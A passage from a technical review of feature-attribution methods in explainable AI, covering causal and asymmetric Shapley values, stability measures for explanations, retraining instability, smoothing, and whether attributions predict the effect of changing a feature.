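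This conflict comes from Jung and colleagues' causal symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for two features if intervening on either has the same effect on the outcome, whatever else one sets. Their irrelevance axiom isn't the cause, because it only specifies when a score must be zero. Setting either X₁ or X₂ to 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so causal symmetry requires their scores to be equal. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 1/2, so each must be 1/4. Keeping both the dummy property and completeness therefore means giving up causal symmetry, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum in effect do by intervening only on the entered numbers.

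### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues offer a way to make the conflict less troublesome. They split each causal Shapley value into two parts:

- The direct part is the change in the expected output when feature i takes its explained value and the distribution of the other unknown features stays the same.
- The indirect part is the further change that occurs because setting feature i shifts those other features.

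When X₂ causes X₁ in the example, x₂ has a direct score of 0 and an indirect score of 1/4, while x₁ has a direct score of 1/4 and an indirect score of 0. The direct part always satisfies the dummy property, for the same reason that marginal Shapley values do. An auditor can therefore use the direct part to see whether the model uses a field, and a social scientist can use the total. However, the direct parts alone no longer add up to the prediction minus the average.

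A model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., illustrates causal Shapley values. Its inputs are the number of days since January 2011, two variables that encode the season, and four weather measurements. The analysis assumes that season affects weather and not the reverse. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season. Causal values credited both season and temperature, which fits the fact that 13 degrees is cool for early October and mild for December.

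Heskes and colleagues argue that people judge an event against what is normal in its context, so they should find the causal explanation more natural. Heskes and colleagues left this claim about readers for future user studies to test. Bucur (2025), one of the method's designers, recommends interventional values specifically to people who want to explain the process that generates the data.

### Choosing the order of features

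Asymmetric Shapley values drop only one of Shapley's axioms, symmetry. They keep completeness, linearity and the game version of the dummy property for any weighting of the orders. The user can put causes first, as in the table above, or effects first to measure what a cause adds once its effects are known.

The choice matters in the earlier lending example, where the model approves exactly the applicants who work full-time, including 80% of men and 40% of women. Suppose half the applicants are men, so that the average approval rate is 0.6. For a man who works full-time:

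- If sex comes first, knowing it raises the expected output from 0.6 to 0.8, and knowing his employment raises it to 1. Each feature scores 0.2.
- If employment comes first, it raises the output from 0.6 to 1. Employment scores 0.4 and sex scores 0.

The first calculation detects a difference between men and women that arises by any route. The second assumes that employment is a legitimate reason for the difference and detects any difference that remains.

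*Asymmetric Shapley values* tests the second kind of calculation on simulated college admissions. In one dataset, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the other, men also received more recommendations, which the data did not record, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The researchers trained a network on each dataset and put department before gender in the ordering. The average score for gender was close to zero in the first case and clearly positive in the second, although the admission rates were almost the same. (The printed formula for the first dataset gives women the higher rate, so its department term seems to have the wrong sign.) The test separates the two cases only because the user first decided that choice of department is a fair reason for a gap.

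In census data, the researchers placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status, in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. The large score shows that sex predicts income well when none of the eight later features is known. It doesn't show that the model uses sex as an input, because a feature can receive credit without being used, as the copied feature did.

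The result that is easiest to check comes from a network that classified recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, as seizure or no seizure. The asymmetric scores, taken in time order, fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the symmetric scores stayed within a factor of ten throughout. To test whether the later steps added so little, the researchers trained separate classifiers on the signal up to each time step. The classifiers' accuracies closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores. For data with a natural order, then, each asymmetric score can be read as the accuracy gained by adding that step.

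### From the prediction to the outcome

A company that wants to know why customers leave may have no model to explain at all. Jung and colleagues define do-Shapley values for such cases by replacing the model's output with the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

If Y is the output of a deterministic model, these are the same as causal Shapley values. Jung and colleagues show that they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms: completeness, causal irrelevance, causal symmetry and causal approximation. Causal approximation requires the scores of any set of features to add up, as closely as a weighted least-squares fit allows, to the expected outcome when those features are set by intervention.

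Unlike Shapley's theorem, this theorem also determines which value function to use, because its axioms refer to interventions. Someone who cares about the model's inputs rather than the world would reject these axioms.

The company can't observe what would have happened with different inputs, so to compute the scores it must work out the effect of every intervention from records of what did happen. For some graphs, no amount of this data is enough. Jung and colleagues prove that the data suffice if no hidden common cause, or chain of them, links a variable to one of its direct effects. One can check this condition quickly, without examining all 2ᵈ sets of features.

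*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* credits each variable only with what it adds to what it inherits from its causes. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, had earlier proposed a measure with the same aim. If someone uploads an unauthorised copy of a video, for instance, the original's creator should get all the credit for whatever the copy achieves. The definition borrows from twin studies. Give a person a hypothetical twin whose value of one variable comes from a fresh random draw of that variable's own noise, with everyone's other noise the same. If Y is the person's outcome and Y′ the twin's, the variable's explainability is:

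Var(Y − Y′) / (2·Var(Y))

Explainability is a share of the variation across a population, not a score for one prediction. In the copied-feature example where X₂ causes X₁, X₁ has no noise of its own, so all its variation comes from X₂. X₂ therefore has an explainability of 1 and X₁ has 0, even though X₁ is the only input the model uses.

The measure has a useful property called ancestral consistency, which conditional Shapley values lack. If a set of variables includes all its own causes in the graph, its explainability does not change when a researcher adds intermediate steps. For example, if sex affects income partly through occupation, adding occupation to the graph does not change the share explained by sex. If the expanded graph includes new causes of the set, the original figure is the explainability of the set and those causes together.

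### When the graph is wrong or unknown

The obvious objection to all these methods is that people rarely know the graph, and data alone usually can't supply it. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* gives a striking example with two variables, W₁ and W₂, that are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The outcome is always their product. Three accounts of how the data arose fit equally well:

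| How the data arose | Explainability of W₁ | Explainability of W₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither variable affects the other | 1 | 1 |
| W₁ affects W₂: W₂ = W₁·E₂ | 0 | 1 |
| W₂ affects W₁: W₁ = W₂·E₁ | 1 | 0 |

E₁ and E₂ are independent random signs. In the second row, Y = W₁·W₁·E₂ = E₂, so W₁ cancels. The analyst could not determine from any dataset whether W₁ explains everything or nothing. Even a known graph may not be enough for this measure, because it compares what would happen to the same person in two situations, and only one is observed. The paper avoids this problem by assuming, roughly, that people keep the same rank in both situations.

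Estimating direct effects on a model's output requires much less causal knowledge than estimating indirect effects. In *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) point out that the output doesn't cause any of the features, so finding its direct causes is enough. They show that data can identify these direct causes if there are no hidden common causes and no cancelling effects, even when the causal arrows between the features remain uncertain. Estimating indirect effects requires knowing those arrows.

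Causal Shapley values don't require the full causal graph either. In *shapr*, which implements both causal and asymmetric values, the user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For causal values, the user also says whether hidden common causes explain the dependence within each group. If all the features are in one group, causal values equal marginal values when the user says hidden common causes explain the dependence, and conditional values when the user says they don't. Leaving the order blank therefore still commits the user to one side of the dispute between marginal and conditional values.

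A mistake in the causal graph does more harm to some methods than to others. In the copied-feature example, if X₁ causes X₂ but the analyst reverses the arrow, the causal score of x₂ rises from 0 to 1/4, while its asymmetric score rises from 0 to 1/2, leaving x₁ with no asymmetric credit. Heskes and colleagues found that even an arrow with no effect can alter asymmetric scores. For XOR with two independent fair coins and a prediction of 1, each coin scores 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second leaves the causal scores the same but changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 1/2. *Asymmetric Shapley values* warns that wrong causal assumptions cancel the method's benefits and advises users to have an expert check them.

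Ng and colleagues try to avoid the need for an expert by learning the graph. Causal SHAP works in three steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, removes links between those that are independent given others, and adds arrowheads where the data allow it.
2. Regressions estimate the strength of each arrow. Multiplying strengths along each path to the outcome and adding up the paths gives a feature's total effect.
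3. The program computes causal Shapley values from the learned graph, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total effects, and rescales the results to restore completeness.

The third step causes problems because the weights come from the feature's effect on the real outcome, not from the model. A feature with no causal path to the outcome therefore always scores zero, even if the model relies on it. If a model predicted cancer risk from coffee alone, and coffee had no causal path to cancer, Causal SHAP would give coffee a score of zero and hide the fault from an auditor looking for it.

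The rescaling also breaks monotone consistency. Ng and colleagues prove this property for the scores before rescaling, then assert it for the final ones. Suppose two independent features have mean zero and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the model x₁ + 4x₂ at (1, 1), the weighted scores are (0.8, 0.8), and rescaling them to sum to 5 gives (2.5, 2.5). For the model x₁ + x₂ at the same point, the final scores are (1.6, 0.4). Feature 1 contributes 1 in both models, but its score falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

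The experiments give the method limited support. In the coffee simulation, the PC algorithm recovered the right graph and Causal SHAP scored smoking 5.35, stress 0.26 and coffee 0. KernelSHAP gave 3.24, 0.36 and 1.95. The reference scores were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress, but they came from applying SHAP with coffee left out. The benchmark thus assumes the point in dispute, that coffee deserves no credit even if the model uses it. (The errors reported as root mean squared errors are actually sums of squared errors, which doesn't change the ranking.)

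Ng and colleagues also tested the methods on two medical datasets where nobody knows the true graph. They added features to a random forest's input from the highest score to the lowest and measured how well it separated the classes, using the area under the curve. For irritable bowel syndrome, with 368 patients and 31 features, the results were:

| Method | Average over five runs | Standard deviation |
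| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 | 0.023 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.859 | 0.024 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.855 | 0.028 |
| SHAP assuming independence | 0.853 | 0.033 |
| Asymmetric values with a learned graph | 0.823 | 0.036 |

Causal SHAP's lead is far smaller than the variation between runs, as is its lead over KernelSHAP on colorectal cancer data (0.627 against 0.626). A badly learned graph could have lowered the figure for asymmetric values, but that gap is also within the noise. The test measures how well a method finds inputs that help the forest predict, whether or not they cause the disease, so it could not show which method had the causal directions right.

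## When is an explanation stable, and what does stability prove?

Analysts can check an explanation's stability with only the model and a way to rerun the explanation method, whereas checking its causal directions takes knowledge they rarely have. Suppose a lender's model refuses two nearly identical applicants, and an unstable explanation method attributes one refusal to income and the other to age. Neither applicant learns much about what to change. Researchers also use "stability" for explanations that stay the same when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or adds a duplicate column to the data.

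### Identity, separability and similarity

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed three axioms for comparing explanation methods:

- Identity: identical inputs get identical explanations.
- Separability: different inputs get different explanations.
- Stability: similar inputs get similar explanations.

Exact Integrated Gradients (IG) satisfies identity because nothing in it is random. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP can violate it. A method with a random element can still be accurate, contrary to what Honegger argues, because an average over random samples can come as close as we like to the exact Shapley value. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate.

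Some good explanations violate separability. Honegger gives the example of two credit card transactions that differ only in the weather, which the fraud model ignores. The correct explanation is the same for both. Marginal Shapley values are always the same for inputs that differ only in an unused feature. Honegger therefore recommends treating the axioms as soft criteria.

The third axiom needs a number for "similar". Write φ(x) for the list of scores at x and ‖·‖ for the length of a list of numbers. There are three common ways to make the axiom precise:

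- Continuity: φ(y) approaches φ(x) as y approaches x.
- A local Lipschitz bound: ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L·‖y − x‖ for every y within some distance of x.
- Maximum sensitivity: the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y within a radius r of x.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the Lipschitz bound as a measure, using the smallest L that works around each input. Yeh and colleagues introduced maximum sensitivity. The Lipschitz bound is the strongest of the three conditions because it implies continuity at x and limits maximum sensitivity to L·r.

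The reverse doesn't hold, because maximum sensitivity can be small while L is large. The gradient of max(0, x) is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its maximum sensitivity is at most 1. But between x = 0.001 and a point just below zero, the gradient changes by 1 over a distance of about 0.001, which makes L about 1,000. Most image networks contain thousands of such kinks, and Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite at them.

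Both measures depend on scale. Recording a height in millimetres instead of metres changes Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, which they call unitless, and doubling every score doubles it. They say no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods. Even that comparison is unreliable between gradients and contributions, which have different units.

### A small step that reverses an explanation

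A method can satisfy every axiom in the uniqueness theorems for IG and still be very unstable. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0). The model returns 1.01 for both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01).

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1), x₁ is always the larger feature, so the slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and IG gives (1.01, 0). On the line to (1, 1.01), x₂ is always larger, and IG gives (0, 1.01). Each score changes by 1.01 while each input changes by 0.01, so the explanation moves 101 times as far as the input. For inputs (1 + t, 1) and (1, 1 + t), the ratio is (1 + t)/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0.

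Shapley values with the same baseline hardly change. At (1.01, 1), feature 1 adds 1.01 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, while feature 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of (0.51, 0.50). At the other input the scores are (0.50, 0.51), so the ratio is 1.

The difference arises because IG uses slopes and Shapley values use outputs. The output of f is continuous, but its slope jumps wherever x₁ = x₂, and the two straight paths from the baseline stay on opposite sides of that boundary. More generally, suppose a model's output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two outputs, so a Shapley value with a single baseline can change by at most 2K times that distance. The same limit holds for marginal Shapley values, which average over baselines.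 It may not hold for conditional Shapley values, because the distribution of the unknown features can change abruptly with the known ones.

IG needs a smoother model. Its Lipschitz constant is at most K + M·D/2 if the gradient's length is at most K and the gradient changes between any two points by at most M times the distance between them. Here D is the larger of the two inputs' distances from the baseline. The first term covers the change in the distance travelled from the baseline, and the second the change in the average slope along the path. No finite M exists for the maximum, so this bound does not apply to it.

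Rounding off the corner restores the bound. The function 0.1·ln(e^(10x₁) + e^(10x₂)) exceeds the maximum by less than 0.07 and has K = 1 and M = 5. IG now gives about (0.518, 0.488) at the first input and (0.488, 0.518) at the second. The ratio falls from 101 to about 3, within the formula's limit of 4.6. A sharper corner means a larger M, so a network can be mathematically smooth and still have explanations that change very quickly.

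### Different answers for the same input

LIME's variation between runs is the simplest kind of instability, since neither the model nor the input changes. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE and random scoring by running each 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. DiCE is based on altered inputs that change the prediction. LIME and SHAP used the same background data and number of samples.

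Each feature's scores over the 50 runs give an estimate of their distribution. The distance between two features' distributions is 1 minus the ratio of the shared area under their curves to the total area the curves cover. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. If the noise is normally distributed, two features whose true scores differ by two standard deviations are 0.81 apart.

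SHAP was the most stable. With a random forest on the customer-churn and diabetes data, its scores were nearly identical in every run, and its k was higher than LIME's for all 50 inputs. The two methods were closer on the heart disease data, where SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of inputs and the reverse was true for 36%. DiCE was sometimes barely better than chance. On the churn data, random scores matched it for 96% of inputs.

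A low k can result from ties between features rather than noise in the method. If two features are equally important, more sampling will not separate them, and an accurate method should leave them tied. Conti and colleagues show in simulations that k falls as more features share the same range of importance. Their measure therefore works well only as a test of whether a reader can trust the order of the top few features.

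*A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure based on the width of a 95% confidence interval for a feature's average score over repeated runs. This measure can be misleading because the interval narrows as the number of runs grows, even if the scores vary just as much from run to run. A user who runs LIME once needs to know how large that variation is. Using more samples per run reduces it, so more computing time can mostly fix this kind of instability.

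### Small changes to the input

Interest in stability grew partly out of attacks on explanations. According to Yeh and colleagues, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that altering an image too slightly for people to notice can substantially change its saliency map.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for such changes systematically. For each test input, they used an optimiser to find the nearby input with the largest ratio of explanation change to input change. They tested LIME and SHAP on random forests for tabular data, and seven methods, including gradient saliency, IG and occlusion, on handwritten digits. Every method's explanations changed a good deal under small perturbations. LIME's changed most, because it scores whole patches of the image and keeps only a few. For one photograph of a dog, the saliency map changed beyond recognition while the network's probability for the right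 breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

The digit and photograph results are convincing, since the network's predictions barely moved. The tabular results are harder to interpret. A random forest's output changes in steps, so an accurate explanation also has to change at each step, and the ratio is large for any input near a step. Random sampling also inflates the ratio, because two runs on the same input can give different explanations, and dividing that difference by a smaller distance gives a larger number.

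One response is to build stability into the model. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), networks that produce their own explanations scored consistently better on this measure than ordinary networks with explanations added afterwards. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

### Retraining the model

Training the same network twice produces two slightly different functions, so even implementation invariance doesn't require their explanations to agree. But a scientist who uses saliency maps to learn about a disease needs the maps to reflect the disease, not the randomness of one training run.

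Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of an image collection, with 500,000 images each, and compared their maps for the same test images. They also tried Gaussian smoothing, which averages an explanation over many noisy copies of the input and is called SmoothGrad when it averages gradients. The similarity index in the table is 1 for identical maps. The overlap is the number of pixels in both networks' top 500, divided by the number in at least one network's top 500.

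| Method | Similarity | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap | Overlap, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| IG | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM and its successor produce coarse heat maps from a late layer of the network. They look far more stable than the other methods by the first measure but only slightly more stable by the second, because two coarse maps can be similar overall and still peak in different places. Choosing 500 pixels at random would give an overlap of about 0.005, so even plain gradients agree more than they would by chance, but few of the top pixels in one map are also in the other.

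For tabular data, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it orders features as the model in question does.
- It is stable, meaning that retraining doesn't change it.
- It is complete, meaning that it has no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of adding up.)

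The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, and one training run produces a model that relies more on the first while another produces one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. Only a tie could satisfy stability, and the third property forbids ties.

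The theorem depends on both kinds of model occurring, and they seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, and the random seed can determine which one ranks as the main driver.

They propose training many models and averaging each feature's importance across them. To rank two features correctly, they recommend at least 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. That means 11 models when Δ is half of σ and 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ, in which case reporting a tie is more sensible.

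The averaged ranking describes what this kind of training tends to produce on this data, which is what the scientist wants. But a borrower's refusal came from one model trained with one seed, and an average over 25 others may not reflect what that model did. Instability under retraining isn't evidence that the original SHAP scores were wrong about the original model.

In the copied-feature example, conditional Shapley values avoid the flip by reporting a tie, at the cost of the dummy property.

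### Duplicated features and the Explanation Reliability Index

Adding a column that repeats existing information, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit beside the same temperature in Celsius, raises a related problem. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in an Explanation Reliability Index with four axioms:

1. Small, non-adversarial changes to the input cause only small changes in the explanation, within a Lipschitz bound.
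2. As one feature becomes a copy of another, merging the two leaves the explanation the same.
3. As changes to the input, the data or the model shrink to nothing, the reliability score approaches 1.
4. A small shift in the distribution of the data causes only a small shift in the average explanation.

The index turns the average change in the explanation, called drift, into a score of 1/(1 + drift). A drift of 0 gives a score of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. It gives separate scores for input noise, redundant features, successive versions of a model, shifts in the data and steps in a time series.

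The second axiom conflicts with the older axioms of completeness and symmetry. Under its definition, merging two features means deleting one score and comparing what is left with the explanation of the merged input. For f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and two features that are always equal, completeness and symmetry require scores of (1/2, 1/2). If the merged model still outputs 1, completeness requires its single feature to score 1, but deleting a score leaves 1/2. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry therefore fails the second axiom. Adding the two scores would have avoided the conflict.

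The benchmark covers brain recordings, phone-sensor data on people's movements, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. On the brain recordings, drift under input noise was 0.95 for SHAP and 1.00 for IG, compared with 7.07 for random scores. Sengupta and colleagues' own earlier method, MCIR, had a drift of exactly 0 for every dataset and every kind of change in the main table. They say this is true by construction, and it is not evidence that MCIR explains anything well. MCIR measures how much information a feature adds about the outcome once its most correlated neighbours are known. The printed formula averages over the whole dataset and doesn't include the individual input, so by that formula adding noise to the input can't change the score.

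The formula doesn't even behave as promised when two columns are identical. Neither column adds anything once the other is known, so both score 0. Deleting one raises the other's score to 1/2 if nothing else in the data correlates with it.

Other entries in the table also look wrong. SHAP has a drift of −0.29 in one cell, but drift is a distance and can't be negative. Random scores drift less over time than SHAP or IG on all three datasets, although the paper says the opposite. The four kinds of change are useful to test, but these numbers are a poor basis for choosing a method.

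### Measurements on language models

For text, researchers usually test stability with paraphrases that preserve the meaning instead of small numerical changes. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compares SHAP explanations of original and paraphrased film reviews for three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). The paper's stability score fell by 9% to 23% after paraphrasing in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and data split.

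Two other papers from 2026 study models that generate text one token at a time. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests its own method, RISE, by paraphrasing the prompt. The scores before and after had a rank correlation of 0.69, and the top five items overlapped by 0.86 on average, so the most important items mostly stayed the same while the order further down changed. The paper defends some of this change, because a paraphrase can alter which parts of a prompt depend on one another.

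*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) rewrites active sentences as passive ones, matches the corresponding words, and compares their ranks in explanations of the Phi-3 medium model. It also adds noise to the internal representation of each token. The paper's own method scores best on both tests. None of these experiments covers a current frontier model, and a paraphrase test can't distinguish an unstable explanation from a model that processes the two wordings differently.

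### When an explanation ought to change

Stability alone proves very little, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. Sengupta and colleagues included a constant explanation in a test of usefulness. They selected features by their explanation scores and measured how much of the variation in an outcome a linear model could predict from them. The model predicted none of the variation using the constant explanation and 87% using gradient times input, which was the most useful method but among the least reliable, with a reliability over time of only 0.21. They nevertheless call reliability a necessary condition for a useful explanation.

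Completeness also sets a minimum amount of change. Moving from x to y must change the sum of the scores by f(y) − f(x), so with d features, the list of scores must move a Euclidean distance of at least |f(y) − f(x)|/√d. Suppose a model approves a loan exactly when income is at least 50,000 dollars. With a baseline of zero income, the score for income is 0 at 49,999 dollars and 1 at 50,000. A method that reported 1/2 for both incomes would be more stable but wrong about both applicants. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that the usual measures assume a smooth model, which this loan model is not.

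Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the same difficulty with an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. They suggest that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the images needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself. This second explanation describes the model's typical behaviour near the input, which is reasonable as long as it isn't presented as the reason for a single decision.

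In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) try to separate the two sources of change by comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour. They divide the percentage change in the attribution scores by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the network's internal representation, or the change in the network's output. If an explanation changes sharply only where the network does, this ratio should be moderate.

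They tested seven methods, including random scores as a control, on credit, bail and income data, with 100 inputs per dataset and 50 small perturbations of each input. SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to representations and outputs, by 12.7% on average.

The output version can rate a method as unstable when its explanation was right to change. In the example with the maximum, both inputs give an output of 1.01, so the change in output is zero and a tiny constant replaces it in the denominator. The Shapley values correctly change by about 2%, because a different feature is now the larger one, but dividing 2% by the tiny constant makes them look extremely unstable. Percentage changes are also a problem for methods with the dummy property, since an unused feature scores 0 and a percentage change from 0 is undefined. A constant explanation still gets a perfect result on all three measures,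 provided its scores aren't zero.

### Smoothing as a remedy

If an explanation changes too sharply between similar inputs, averaging it over nearby inputs will smooth it. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), SmoothGrad satisfies a Lipschitz bound whenever the model's slopes are bounded. The Lipschitz constant is proportional to the steepest slope divided by the width of the noise, and it doesn't grow with the number of features.

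For max(x₁, x₂), the plain gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01), so it changes 100 times as much as the input. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53) at the same two points, which lowers the ratio to a little under 6.

The obvious worry is that smoothing makes the explanation less faithful. To test this, Yeh and colleagues define infidelity. They pick random changes I to the input, use the scores to predict how far the output will fall, and average the squared error:

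infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, so the scores act as slopes. Which method has the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of I. The gradient does best when I consists of very small changes to one feature at a time. When I is a single change all the way to the baseline, infidelity is zero exactly when the scores, multiplied by that change, satisfy completeness. With another choice, the best scores correspond to Shapley values. Low infidelity therefore means that an explanation predicts the effects of the kind of change chosen.

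Smoothing can reduce infidelity when those changes are large. One example starts at (1.01, 1) and lowers either x₁ or x₂ by 0.5, with equal probability. Lowering x₁ reduces the maximum by only 0.01, because x₂ is then the larger feature. Lowering x₂ has no effect. The gradient predicts falls of 0.5 and 0, so its infidelity is 0.12. SmoothGrad predicts about 0.26 and 0.24, so its infidelity is 0.06. If the changes are 0.005 instead, the gradient's predictions are exact, but SmoothGrad's are not.

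Yeh and colleagues prove that the maximum sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average maximum sensitivity of the original over the neighbourhood used for smoothing. They also prove that the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the original's average infidelity over that neighbourhood. C₁ is small if the model's response to the changes I varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the explanations' errors there. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if errors at neighbouring points have opposite signs and cancel.

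So smoothing provably helps, relative to that average, when C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6. The printed theorem allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but the limit is meaningless once C₁ reaches 1/4, because its denominator is then zero or negative. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one referee asked whether anyone can estimate the two constants in practice. Without estimates, a user can't tell in advance whether the guarantee applies.

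The experiments mostly support the claim that moderate smoothing does no harm:

| Data and method | Sensitivity | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity | Infidelity, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, IG | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Small photographs, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Large photographs, gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

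Smoothing helped greatly on the digits. On the large photographs, it halved sensitivity and left infidelity about the same. It didn't change sensitivity on the small photographs.

Ye and Farnia seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that smoothing reduces fidelity. They prove that their upper limit on the loss of fidelity grows in proportion to the width of the noise, and in their experiments the loss itself also grows. But they define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so any smoothing that changes the map counts as a loss, whereas Yeh and colleagues compare the explanation with the model's output after substantial changes to the input. The example with the maximum shows how both findings can hold, because SmoothGrad moves away from the exact local slope and gets better at predicting large changes. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for debugging and more for scientific discovery,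 which fits this reading.

It is less clear whether people understand smoothed explanations any better. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to recognise birds and frogs from a picture and another to do so from a caption beside it. They then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which half of the image each network used. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47% to 50%, which is what guessing would give. An explanation designed to minimise infidelity for removing one half or the other reached 88%, though its design matched the question people were asked.

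## Do attributions predict what happens when a feature changes?

People often read an attribution as advice. A rejected loan applicant who sees a large score for income will want to know whether earning more would change the decision. The attribution can answer that only if its scores agree with what the model does when income changes. The simplest version of counterfactual consistency for attributions makes three demands, each for changes up to some size δ:

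- If a feature's score is positive, raising the feature raises the output.
- If the score is negative, raising the feature lowers the output.
- If the score is zero, changing the feature does nothing.

Applicants need the first two for recourse, which means finding a change that leads to a better decision. Auditors need the third to detect spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the predicted probability of disease. These requirements are weaker than low infidelity, which also requires the scores to predict how much the prediction changes.

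### Linear models and the sign of a score

Shapley values fail the first two demands even for linear models. Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model with independent features is its slope times its distance from the mean. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every 10,000 dollars of income, and the average income is 50,000 dollars. The Shapley value of income is then −4 for an applicant who earns 30,000 dollars and +4 for one who earns 70,000, although the same raise would increase both applicants' credit scores equally.

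A reader can fix this by dividing the score by the distance from the mean, which gives 2 for both applicants. This fails only for someone who earns exactly 50,000 dollars, whose income scores zero.

The fix can also fail when the model is curved. Let f(x) = x² − x, with input x = 1 and a baseline of +√0.75 or −√0.75 (about ±0.866) with equal probability. The model has only one feature, so completeness alone determines that feature's score. The output is 0 at x = 1, −0.116 at the upper baseline and 1.616 at the lower one. The average baseline output is 0.75, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

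Yet the slope at x = 1 is 2·1 − 1 = +1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. Dividing the attribution by the distance from the mean leaves it unchanged, because the baseline averages 0 and the distance is therefore 1.

The score of −0.75 has the wrong sign because of the distant baseline. Measured from 0.866 alone, the score would be +0.116, which has the right sign. Measured from −0.866 alone, it would be −1.616, which is larger in magnitude and so makes the average negative. The score correctly compares the output at 1 with the average output at the baselines, but the applicant asked about the next step.

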